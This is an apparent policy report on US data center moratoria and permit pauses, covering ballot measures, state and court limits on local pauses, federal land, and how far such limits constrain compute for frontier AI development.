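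Some construction permits also went through despite the order. The commission suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and told developers to apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The commission resumed issuing permits on November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information, though ERCOT had not yet published any findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first permits appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase in South Texas.

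The National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, despite claims that Texas had lifted its whole freeze. Those claims stemmed from news that permits had resumed. ERCOT has until December 10 to file its reports, and the Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them on December 17.

ERCOT's preliminary sorting in September suggests that the audit will remove many projects from consideration, at least for now.

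| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally placed in the top tier for Batch Zero | 204 | 66,400 MW |
| Placed in a lower tier for further study | 158 | 127,900 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302,200 MW |

ERCOT excluded about 60 percent of the power in the table, but the top tier alone would still equal almost three quarters of the grid's record demand, enough for about 330 campuses of 200 MW each. If the audit frees ERCOT from studying projects that nobody will build, serious developers could connect sooner than they would have without the pause.

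Texas may soon have another pause. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027. She has promised an immediate moratorium that would last until legislators pass stricter rules.

### What voters decided in November

On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review (2026). The states were California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. In Ohio, which had the most measures, a ban on large data centers in Sunbury won 79 percent of the vote and restrictions in Perry won 87 percent, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A 25 MW limit in Trenton, Ohio, won 80 percent.

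Other sources give different totals. Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures in the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026). The totals probably differ because sources define a data center measure differently. For example, WVXU's list of Ohio votes includes attempts to recall officials who had supported data centers. Other lists might leave these out because a recall doesn't change any rules.

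Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted at least 50 ballot measures on data centers in 2026. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and that 46 of those results favored greater limits. The 47 include votes from earlier in the year, so the claim that voters passed 46 of 47 measures in November seems mistaken. They probably include an April vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that required voter approval for any data center tax incentive above $10 million.

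Sources also disagree about how many of the measures were bans. No state held a statewide vote on a ban, although The New Republic's headline said that all ten states had voted to ban data centers. According to the article itself, at least 33 communities voted to keep data centers out, and at least six of those voted to ban construction and stop every planned facility.

The figure of 33 probably includes size caps like Trenton's, which still allow smaller data centers. The National Law Review emphasizes that many measures were narrower than a ban, such as size caps, pauses of about 180 days, and requirements for voters to approve large projects. A vote against a measure could also count as a vote for limits, as when voters in one community rejected a proposal to open public land to data centers.

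The one result that favored developers came from Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where voters rejected extra review requirements for some industrial projects, including data centers. Applied Digital was already building a large data center there, with Oracle as the planned customer. A city councilman warned that the company might respond to the measure by removing its site from the town, which would cost Harwood tax revenue. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce also opposed the measure. Even the man who led the campaign for it said he would have voted no based on the town's ballot wording.

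In Ohio, most projects that have permits or are under construction can probably continue as planned, WVXU reported. The state has more than 200 planned or unfinished projects, so the votes may take years to have much effect on computing power there. Campaigners are collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment that would ban large data centers. The proposal didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot.

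Officials scheduled further votes for December 1 in Arkansas and December 15 in North Dakota, on whether to finance or prohibit data centers.

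## How long American pauses can last: courts, state law and federal override

State laws limit how long a local pause on data centers can last, judges scrutinize long pauses more strictly, and developers can sue to end one early. A state legislature can also cancel a lawful pause, and the federal government can offer developers land where local zoning generally doesn't apply.

### Time limits and how pauses end

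Bommarito found 154 moratorium texts that gave a length in days, and at least three quarters of them were for a year or less. One reason is that at least 13 states have statutes that expressly allow local moratoria but usually limit how long they can last.

| State | First term | Longest total | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years | A four-fifths vote and an immediate threat to health, safety or welfare |
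| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months | A link to the community's long-term plan |
| Minnesota | 12 months | About 30 months | A link to the community's long-term plan |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No limit | A hearing and new findings before each renewal |
| Maine | 180 days | No limit | A shortage of public facilities, or inadequate existing rules |
| Vermont | 2 years | Renewable | A public hearing |

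A first moratorium in California is short, so councils there must vote again to extend it. Gilroy adopted a 45-day pause on September 14, 2026, and five weeks later extended it to September 2027, according to Gilroy Dispatch's *City Council extends Gilroy’s moratorium on data centers*. Mendocino County has extended its pause to 2028, with an exception based on a 3 MW threshold. The only supervisor to vote no said officials had worked out that threshold over lunch, Coryell (2026) reported in *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*.

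Indio, in the California desert, has used the last extension of its pause, which now runs to October 16, 2027. Its staff are drafting a permanent ban and hope to have it ready early in 2027. Bluto (2026), in *Indio Extends Data Center Pause Another Year*, says this takes so long because the city has more than 30 "specific plans", custom zoning rules for particular areas that override the general code. Staff have to consult tribes and also check every plan, since a developer might otherwise find one that still allows a data center.

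Many pauses end when new rules replace them. Social Circle, Georgia, paused data centers for 90 days in September 2025, extended the pause once, and then began requiring a special use permit. Other pauses expire with no replacement, as seems to have happened with a 90-day pause in Douglas County, Georgia. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew a billion-dollar project after the township imposed a six-month pause.

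East Wenatchee, Washington, restricted cryptocurrency mining and data processing in 2018 while it studied their noise, fire risk and electricity demand. In 2019 it adopted permanent limits on the location and noise of such sites, and required a check that the local utility had enough power.

### Where a county gets its power

American states have a general power to protect public health, safety and welfare, known as the police power, which the federal government lacks. States delegate some of this power to local governments through enabling laws, most of which follow a model that the Commerce Department published in the 1920s. A county or city can then pause construction by ordinance, but the ordinance is void if the state never delegated the power to do so. A statewide pause such as New York's doesn't depend on this delegation, though a governor still needs legal authority to order one.

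States differ on what a local government may do when the enabling law doesn't address the question. About 31 apply some form of Dillon's Rule, which limits a local government to powers that the state expressly granted, powers implied by that grant, and powers essential to the local government's purposes. Under this rule, judges resolve doubts against the local government. Under home rule, a city can act unless the state has prohibited it. Many states mix the two. Ohio's constitution gives home rule to cities and villages but not to counties or townships, so a township's pause there has a weaker legal basis than a city's.

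Once a local government has the power, courts give it a great deal of freedom. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio village's zoning ordinance and said judges must accept a zoning decision if its validity is "fairly debatable". To win, a landowner must show that the rule is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial connection to public health, safety, morals or welfare.

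A developer therefore gains little by persuading a judge that a pause is unwise. It has a better chance if it shows that the county lacked the power to impose the pause or skipped a required step. Bommarito says courts most often strike down moratoria because of procedural mistakes.

### Virginia, where localities can't impose a pause

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but its local governments can't pause them. In 1974 Fairfax County stopped accepting site plans and preliminary subdivision plans. The state's supreme court struck down this moratorium in *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975) because Virginia's zoning laws didn't give counties the power to impose one, expressly or by implication.

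Greene County had instead put the whole county into a single temporary zoning district while it wrote permanent rules, which eventually created eight districts. In *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals* (1977), the court found the temporary scheme arbitrary because it had no relationship to the permanent one. Virginia counties therefore can't freeze applications, either directly or by calling the freeze temporary zoning.

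Loudoun County says on its website that its board has no authority to impose a blanket moratorium. The pause that a county supervisor proposed in July 2026 would probably need permission from the state legislature. In March 2025 the board did end developers' automatic right to build data centers in key industrial districts. Developers there now need a special exception, which the county decides case by case. Applications the county accepted before February 2025 stayed under the old rules.

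This took more than a year, and developers could keep applying in the meantime. But case-by-case approval has no time limit, so it may restrict construction for longer than a moratorium would, depending on how often the board rejects applications.

In 2001, Pennsylvania's supreme court also ruled out local moratoria. New Jersey law bans almost all of them. One exception allows a pause of up to six months if a health professional certifies a clear and imminent danger to residents' health.

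### Challenges to authority and procedure

Texas counties, unlike cities, generally can't zone land. After Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a data center moratorium, a developer sued it in federal court for $100 million. The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the pause two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Hood County's commissioners rejected a pause after a state senator wrote that they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

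Pauses on electricity service raise the separate question of whether local governments have the authority to impose them. In June 2026 a developer sued Eagan, Minnesota, over its moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that the state utility commission regulates electricity demand and the city has no authority over it.

A local government with the power to impose a moratorium can still lose in court if it adopts one incorrectly. A moratorium suspends part of a zoning ordinance, and courts in many states require a council to do that by passing another ordinance, after public notice and a hearing. A South Carolina court struck down a building moratorium in 1993 because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. About 24 percent of the texts in Bommarito's study are resolutions, which are less formal than ordinances. Many of these are from Georgia, where the state supreme court allows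 them.

Officials also have to use the pause for the study they promised. Minnesota's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a moratorium is valid only if the local government acts in good faith and carries out that study promptly. A county that extends its pause without having worked on the study gives a developer good evidence that it wanted a ban all along.

### When a pause takes property or stops a protected project

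The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that restricts land too severely can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a government must normally pay if it permanently removes all economic use of a property.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court decided whether the same rule applies to moratoria. The agency had stopped development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months while it wrote a land use plan. More than 2,000 property owners sued, arguing that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court rejected this argument 6-3, saying judges must consider the property's value over its whole life, including after the pause ends.

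Suppose a site will be worth $10 million once the owner can sell it to a data center developer, and investors expect an 8 percent annual return. A one-year pause reduces the site's value today to about $9.3 million, a loss of 7 percent, and a three-year pause reduces it to $7.9 million, a loss of 21 percent. Either loss would look total if it were measured only over the months of the pause.

Owners can still win compensation if a pause is unfair in their case. Judges weigh the economic loss, how far the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment plans, and the nature of the government's action. A pause on every data center in a county is easier to defend than one aimed at a single developer. The Tahoe ruling set no maximum length, but the majority said a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The three-year pause in East Fishkill, New York, is longer than the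 one the Court upheld. New York has no fixed limit, but its courts allow pauses only for a reasonable time.

A developer who can't show a taking may still have vested rights under state law. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West has sued to overturn Chatham County's moratorium. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county issued a permit confirming that zoning rules allowed it. If the court agrees that this created vested rights, the project can go ahead despite the pause.

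States differ on when those rights begin. The Legal 500 notes that in some, the developer must have started physical work as well as owning the land and holding a permit. This matters a great deal for data centers because developers spend heavily on land, engineering and power agreements before construction starts.

Local governments can avoid the dispute by leaving approved projects alone, but this often disappoints the people who wanted the pause. Gilroy's pause doesn't affect the Amazon data center that prompted it. Pittsburg, California, approved a 45-day pause in October 2026 that could stop the second and third buildings of a planned campus but not the first, which the city had approved in 2024. One resident called the pause "completely useless", according to KTVU's *Pittsburg approves 45-day data center moratorium*.

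### Can a town ban data centers permanently?

Some states don't let a local government completely exclude a lawful type of business. A Legal 500 article says a permanent ban on data centers would almost certainly fail in court, but that is probably too strong for the whole country, because state laws differ and, as the article acknowledges, courts have decided few data center cases. A developer threatened to sue Monterey Park, California, over its ban but later backed down. A permanent size cap should be easier to defend, since smaller data centers stay legal.

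A council can't avoid this problem by renewing a pause indefinitely. A federal appeals court warned in 1984 that a "temporary" label without any basis is "but a ruse".

### Missing definitions, exemptions and reasons

Many pauses would be hard to defend because officials wrote them badly. About 83 percent of the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed in detail cover data centers, and 59 percent don't define the restricted use. A developer could use that gap to argue that its building is a "colocation center" or "server farm" and therefore exempt. It could also argue that the pause is too vague to enforce, or so broad that it covers the server room in an ordinary office. Lordstown, Ohio, dealt with the last problem by exempting server rooms smaller than 500 square feet.

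Seventy-seven percent of the texts have no exemptions, which causes trouble when a project is already under way. Only 9 percent exempt approved projects, and 5 percent exempt applications filed before the pause. Without an exemption, a developer in either position can argue that the county ignored money the developer had spent in reliance on the old rules, which helps both a vested-rights claim and a takings claim. A waiver process would let officials deal with these cases individually, but only 6 percent of the texts have one.

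About a quarter of the texts contain no written reasons for the pause, known as findings, and fewer than a quarter contain detailed ones. Judges rely on findings to decide whether a pause has a legitimate purpose. Almost none of the texts suspend state-law deadlines for permit decisions, so a developer could argue that officials still had to meet them.

The study may exaggerate these gaps. When Bommarito's sample grew from 98 to 348 texts, the share with no findings rose from 14 to 25 percent, partly because the larger sample contained more meeting minutes and short motions. Some of those councils may have given fuller reasons in other documents. Courts don't always strike down a pause because of such a gap, and a pause that nobody challenges stays in force even if it is flawed.

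### Imperial County: struck down, then replaced

Imperial County, on California's border with Mexico, shows what can happen when the reasons for a pause are weak. A developer, Sebastian Rucci, proposed a data center complex of nearly a million square feet beside a residential neighborhood. The complex could use more electricity than the whole county used in 2024 and about 750,000 gallons of water a day, according to KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026). In April 2026 the county's supervisors approved a merger of land parcels that cleared the way for the project.

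Some residents tried to put a ban on the November ballot that would also have cancelled projects the county had already approved. Rucci sued the county's election office on behalf of a local consultant and several residents, arguing that the measure went too far. Its sponsors withdrew it. One of them, Christopher Scurries, later said that as working-class residents they "couldn't take the financial risk" of a lawsuit, KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* reports.

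After months of protest, the supervisors voted unanimously on June 16 to pause data centers for 45 days, and in July they extended the pause to mid-2027. Rucci sued again. California allows such an emergency pause only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In a tentative decision in August, Judge Jeffrey Jones wrote that the county's findings showed only "concerns and the possibility of conflict with regulations still being studied" (KPBS, *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium*, 2026). He struck down the pause in his final ruling in September.

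Rucci still couldn't start building after the ruling, because on September 9 another judge, Brooks Anderholt, had overturned the county's approval of the land merger. Anderholt ruled that officials should first have studied the environmental effects of the whole project. KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026) says county planners will essentially have to start again. The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club brought that case, which may delay the complex longer than the pause would have.

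On October 6 the supervisors repealed the old pause and unanimously adopted a new one. El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026) describes the court-ordered repeal. In the new ordinance, the county calls data centers a "current and immediate threat" to the valley's water supply and energy production. As evidence, it cites Anderholt's ruling, several pending data center applications north of the city of Imperial, and new federal guidelines for the Colorado River.

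The pending applications are probably the county's best new evidence of an immediate threat. A California appeals court held in 2019 that early inquiries and meetings with city staff didn't amount to one, but an application is a more definite step. Anderholt's ruling may help less. It supports the claim that the project could do harm, but it also means the project can't go ahead without a review, so the danger looks less immediate.

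The new pause could face another objection. Bommarito reads California's law as allowing only one emergency pause every two years, though the county could reply that the court had cancelled the first one.

Two supervisors now want to put a ban to voters. The other three want to hear first from an advisory committee that reports in January. A special election would cost about $500,000, while waiting for the 2028 primary would probably add no cost.

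According to KPBS, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the case was unlikely to set a far-reaching precedent. But the case has already influenced Calipatria, in the same county, where a council member warned in July that a sudden ban carried a high risk of litigation, then voted against advancing one. A lawsuit can therefore discourage restrictions even where no developer has sued.

### When a state overrides its counties

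A state can take back the power it gave local governments to restrict data centers. West Virginia did so in 2025 for projects it certifies as "high-impact data centers". Counties and cities there can't apply their own zoning, noise or lighting rules to these projects or require local building permits, though the state building code still applies. The law didn't create comprehensive state rules on noise or water to replace the local ones, and by late 2025 some legislators wanted to restore local control.

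West Virginia was the only state to have overridden local data center rules this completely by April 2026, but states have overridden local rules for other industries. In 2023, Illinois banned local moratoria on commercial solar and wind farms in agricultural and industrial areas. Michigan lets local governments keep control of large renewable projects only if their rules meet state standards. A state that wanted more AI investment could apply either approach to data centers.

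Overrides can also fail politically. Arkansas limited local regulation of cryptocurrency mines in 2023, then returned some local powers the next year after complaints about noise. A federal court then blocked the changes.

Most recent state laws on data centers, by contrast, tighten rules or cut incentives. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 laws and resolutions from the 2026 legislative sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut existing incentives. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills. CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* reports that the bills give communities more say over sites and require land use permits and environmental review. Industry groups warned that the rules would drive investment to other states.

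### Federal permits and federal land

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits. Such an order can shorten the wait for a federal wetland permit, for example, but it doesn't cancel a county's zoning rules. Congress could override those rules by passing a law, within constitutional limits.

Federal land offers a more direct way around local opposition, because local zoning generally doesn't apply there. The Energy Department has made sites available in Kentucky and Ohio. According to TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*, Brookfield, an investment company, is pursuing a large campus at a nuclear enrichment site in Kentucky, and Carlyle and CyrusOne are developing projects on Army-controlled land in Texas and Utah. These campuses still need electricity and water, so a utility or state regulator may be able to delay them even if a county can't.

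Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced a bill on November 11, 2026, that would ban data centers and their supporting infrastructure on land that the Forest Service and the Interior Department manage, unless Congress approves them. The government also couldn't sell or transfer the land for data centers. If a buyer broke the rule, the land could return to public ownership. The bill has 13 cosponsors, all Democrats.

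As TechRadar describes it, Dexter's bill would protect forests and grazing land from future data centers but wouldn't cover the Energy Department and Army sites where companies are already planning them. Those sites may be the most useful to developers, and some already have industrial infrastructure.

Other Democrats are working on similar measures. Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan plans to revive her No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act, which House Republicans blocked. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will lead the Senate's energy committee, is preparing legislation, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*.

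Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. American Journal News, a partisan outlet, put their gains at 44 House seats and nine Senate seats by November 19 and expected them to hold 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a ban on using federal land. Trump could veto the ban, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. He can therefore probably keep offering federal sites until his term ends in January 2029, but he would need Democratic votes for any law that cancelled local pauses.

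## Do local limits reduce the compute available to frontier AI?

Local limits have so far done little to reduce the computing capacity available to frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2,300 MW, compared with the 38,000 MW that developers expect to open in 2027. Losing the delayed capacity would set the total back by less than a month. Wider limits could delay frontier developers by several months, but only if they couldn't build elsewhere, and for now most of them can.

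### One campus and one city

After almost four years of frozen grid connections, Dublin's whole data center market was about 1,150 MW in mid-2025. A single AI campus can now be nearly as large. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies satellite images and permits, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW in November 2026 and that a campus Anthropic and Amazon share in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW.

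These figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch assumes that cooling and other overheads add about 20 percent at the peak for a company like Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Colossus 2 means a range of 680 to 1,320 MW.

If Dublin's data center capacity would have doubled without the freeze, then the freeze kept out about as much capacity as one campus in Indiana now has.

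The table lists Epoch's three largest operating campuses and five largest planned ones. Two campuses are on both lists.

| Campus | State | MW in November 2026 | Planned MW | Statewide pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 | None |
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 in 2027 | None |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 | Below 1,531 | On large grid connections |
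| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Below 824 | 2,263 in 2028 | None |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Below 824 | 1,750 in 2028 | None |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | Below 824 | 1,632 in 2028 | None |

Texas is the only one of these states with a pause, and the pause doesn't affect the buildings already running at Abilene. A new building there might have to wait if it needed 75 MW or more from the grid.

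Towns or counties near these campuses may have limits. Marshall County, Indiana, which borders the county containing New Carlisle, has permanently banned data centers. But Epoch lists a planned campus only after construction has started, and local pauses normally don't apply to projects already under construction.

For the same reason, Epoch's list can't show campuses that a moratorium stopped before construction. Two large projects are at risk. Nickelsburg reports in *How the blue wave affects Microsoft and Amazon’s data center ambitions* that voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed their 25 MW limit hoping to block an 18-building Amazon campus. Microsoft plans a 2,000 MW campus in Pecos, Texas, where the incoming governor has promised a moratorium. The campus will have its own gas plant, so the current grid pause doesn't stop it, but a ban on construction could.

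### What the billion-dollar totals count

The best-known estimates of blocked investment come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI consulting firm 10a Labs. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers about two years up to March 2025. Data Center Watch's later totals are larger.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
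| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The periods overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. The value for all of 2025 is slightly uncertain because Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives both $152 billion and $156 billion. Industrial Info Resources' *Data center opposition growing across states* (2026) reports that of the 48 projects in 2025, 31 were canceled and 17 were delayed. The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and from a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) summarizes.

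Only Data Center Watch's first report comes with a free list of projects. The organization sells the details of its later reports, and the *Q2 2025 Update* costs $2,500.

The list uses broad definitions. A project counts as blocked if officials reject it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule for any length of time and the developer is still seeking approval. For example, a data center in Santa Clara, California, was delayed for five months before the city council approved it. It appears in the total at $79 million, the price the developer had paid for the property.

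Moratoria didn't stop any of the six blocked projects. Developers withdrew four, one town removed data centers from its zoning rules, and a port authority cancelled the last after voters recalled two officials. Lawsuits are holding up the largest delayed project, worth $24.7 billion, in Virginia, where local governments can't impose moratoria. The $64 billion total therefore includes projects affected by opposition of every kind. Data Center Watch also warns that attributing a delay to opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

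Much of the blocked investment soon reappeared. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby in August with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the replacement as a separate project, so its total for blocked projects still includes the original $14 billion. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, then returned to the same site with a building a third of the size. The two withdrawn projects make up about 80 percent of the $18 billion in blocked projects.

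Seven of the ten delayed projects had won some form of local approval by March 2025. Officials had initially rejected or postponed four of these, worth about $4 billion of the $46 billion. Opponents or newly elected officials were still contesting the other three. The list doesn't follow any project to completion, so it doesn't show how much was eventually built.

Dollar totals are also hard to compare with the industry's spending. Tom's Hardware compares the $68 billion for one quarter with the $745 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to invest in 2026. But the $745 billion covers a single year, while developers would spend the $68 billion over several years and may still spend it after a delay.

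Capacity in megawatts is a better measure. The 2,300 MW that Tom's Hardware attributes to bans is about 6 percent of the 38,000 MW due in 2027. *Data center diaspora*, by Sunnucks, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis which finds that moratoria could delay up to 45 percent of planned American data centers, but that figure includes plans that developers might drop anyway.

Many data centers open late without any moratorium. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected delays for 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due that year, which together would need 16,000 MW. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition among the causes. Up to 11,000 MW of that year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026). A town's moratorium may add no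 further delay to a project that was already going to be two years late.

### Where a blocked project can go

The simplest way for developers to avoid a local limit is to move a short distance. A $20 billion data center for Elon Musk's company xAI left Memphis for Mississippi after local opposition, according to a news report cited in AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*. Tract took only three months to announce its replacement project near Phoenix.

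A developer can also avoid a new local dispute by expanding an existing campus. Planned expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would together add about 1,470 MW, more than Dublin's entire data center market.

Moving to a friendlier state is getting harder. "Texas was supposed to be the backup option of everyone," Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Nickelsburg after the November elections. Ohio and Georgia also elected governors who promised restrictions. An executive quoted by Sunnucks said 26 percent of the 633,000 MW of planned AI capacity tracked by the energy data firm Modo Energy is in states whose new governors want an immediate halt. The other 74 percent is elsewhere. Developers will never build most of the 633,000 MW, so the percentages are more useful than the total.

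A developer that can't get a grid connection can build its own power supply. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares a grid connection with off-grid gas plants and off-grid solar panels with batteries. Each option's cost includes the value of the computing a developer loses while waiting for power.

Grid queues exceed five years in some regions, and the wait for a new gas turbine is four to seven years. Newkirk and colleagues cite an estimate that a solar and battery system takes two years to permit and build. A direct-current version, which avoids some conversion losses, was rarely the cheapest option per kilowatt-hour. But when they counted the computing lost to delays, it was the cheapest in 85 percent of American locations, or 55 percent if developers could get gas plants faster.

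Developers are already choosing on-site power. An analyst told S&P Global that about 55,000 MW of generation beside data centers is in the early stages of construction in North America. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals are AI campuses planned to run entirely off the grid. A connection freeze like Dublin's would therefore not affect many of the projects that matter most to frontier AI. A zoning pause would stop them, as would New York's and Oregon's pauses on environmental permits if the power plant needed such a permit.

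Companies can move training abroad more easily than they can move the work of serving customers, because no user is waiting for an immediate answer during training. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) calculates that siting data centers worldwide and sending AI work to them could relieve more than 95 percent of the capacity facing grid connection delays. The estimate assumes that governments let companies move data and build data centers across borders freely. It also leaves out data security, though a company may be unwilling to keep its most valuable model in a country it doesn't trust.

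Some companies are already looking abroad. The day after the November elections, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced $15 billion of data center investment in Malaysia, where Johor's data center industry had already grown during Singapore's pause on new data centers. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it is considering sites worldwide to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Other governments may compete for the projects. Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises countries that want AI investment to clear permit backlogs and grid connection queues.

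These moves don't show that American limits are pushing the industry out. One executive quoted by Sunnucks called the trend "diversification, not an exodus". Alphabet must have planned its Malaysian investment long before the votes, and Uptime Institute found that North America accounted for 80 percent of the power in large projects proposed in 2025.

**Existing chips.** A company can also move chips from serving customers to training, which needs no permit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power to improve its AI, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If the company moved a third of the customers' share to improving its AI, that work would get 65 percent instead of 50, an increase of 30 percent. A company whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year would need about three and a half months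 of new construction to gain as much. But the company would have to turn customers away, and it could make a shift of this size only three times before it had no computing power left to serve them.

An AI company could also buy or rent chips that other companies are using. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company can own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips. A company whose share rose from 10 to 20 percent would double its computing power even if nobody built another data center.

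### Can a county check how much power a site uses?

A limit on a site's power use works only if somebody can measure that use. When Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month pause on large data centers, Commissioner Larissa Williamson said she didn't know how the county would make sure operators used only the amount of power they had certified. She said the county has "no enforcement powers over the electrical usage", according to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026).

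The electric utility knows how much electricity a data center draws from the grid because it reads the meter, but it may treat that figure as confidential. The meter also doesn't measure power that the site generates for itself. Public records don't supply the missing information, as Sultana and Ahmed found in Illinois.

Outside estimates of a site's power use are too rough to check compliance with a small cap. If Epoch's margin of error applied at this scale, a site estimated at 25 MW could be using anywhere from 18 to 35 MW. It also matters whether the limit covers only the computers or the whole site, since computers that draw 25 MW could bring the site's total to 30 or 35 MW once cooling is included.

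Some places limit floor space instead, which an inspector can check. Durham's pause exempts data centers below 100,000 square feet if they use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel generators. Groton, Connecticut, bans data centers above 12,500 square feet. Two Virginia proposals on Data Center Watch's list would fit 20 to 26 MW into 100,000 square feet, so for buildings like those, Durham's limit is roughly equivalent to the usual 25 MW cap. But racks of recent AI chips use much more power in the same space, so a floor limit that seems strict today may allow far more computing in a few years.

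A county could solve part of the problem by requiring, as a condition of each permit, monthly reports of peak demand from the utility and any on-site power plant. For frontier AI, though, the problem matters mainly for sites near the cap, because an operator might pass off a 35 MW site as 25 MW but couldn't hide a 1,000 MW campus.

### Approved sites become more valuable

When new sites are hard to get, existing ones face less competition. The National Law Review reports early signs that operating data centers and fully approved projects are becoming more valuable and may command higher rents.

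Frontier developers can often pay those higher prices. Suppose companies plan 1,000 MW of new capacity in a region, 300 MW for frontier AI and 700 MW for ordinary business computing, and local limits remove 200 MW. If both uses were cut by the same percentage, frontier AI would lose 60 MW. If frontier developers outbid the other customers, the full 200 MW would come out of business computing.

AI companies already use computing capacity owned by competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data center and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company, as its owner.

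Size caps could affect frontier AI disproportionately, because a 25 MW limit leaves room for many business data centers but not for a frontier campus. A company could spread a training run across many smaller sites, but it would need fast links between them. The total capacity that a limit removes is therefore only a starting point for estimating how much frontier AI loses.

### When chips or power run out first

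An AI company needs sites, electricity and chips, and whichever is scarcest limits its computing power. Suppose that next year the industry has enough approved sites for 15,000 MW, enough electricity for 12,000 MW and enough chips for 10,000 MW. Chips then limit it to 10,000 MW. If moratoria remove 20 percent of the site capacity, 12,000 MW remain and the industry's computing power doesn't change. If they remove 40 percent, 9,000 MW remain and the industry loses 10 percent of its computing power.

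Power is often scarcer than land. Ma describes power availability as the dominant constraint on where developers build, and Newkirk and colleagues report multi-year backlogs for transformers and other grid equipment. Where the connection queue is five years long, a one-year zoning pause may not delay a project, because the developer can keep its place in the queue during the pause.

Chip supply has limits too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, though it expects the industry to overcome such obstacles. It cites an estimate that by 2030 a company could train a model with 100,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Continuing current trends would require only a 10,000-fold increase.

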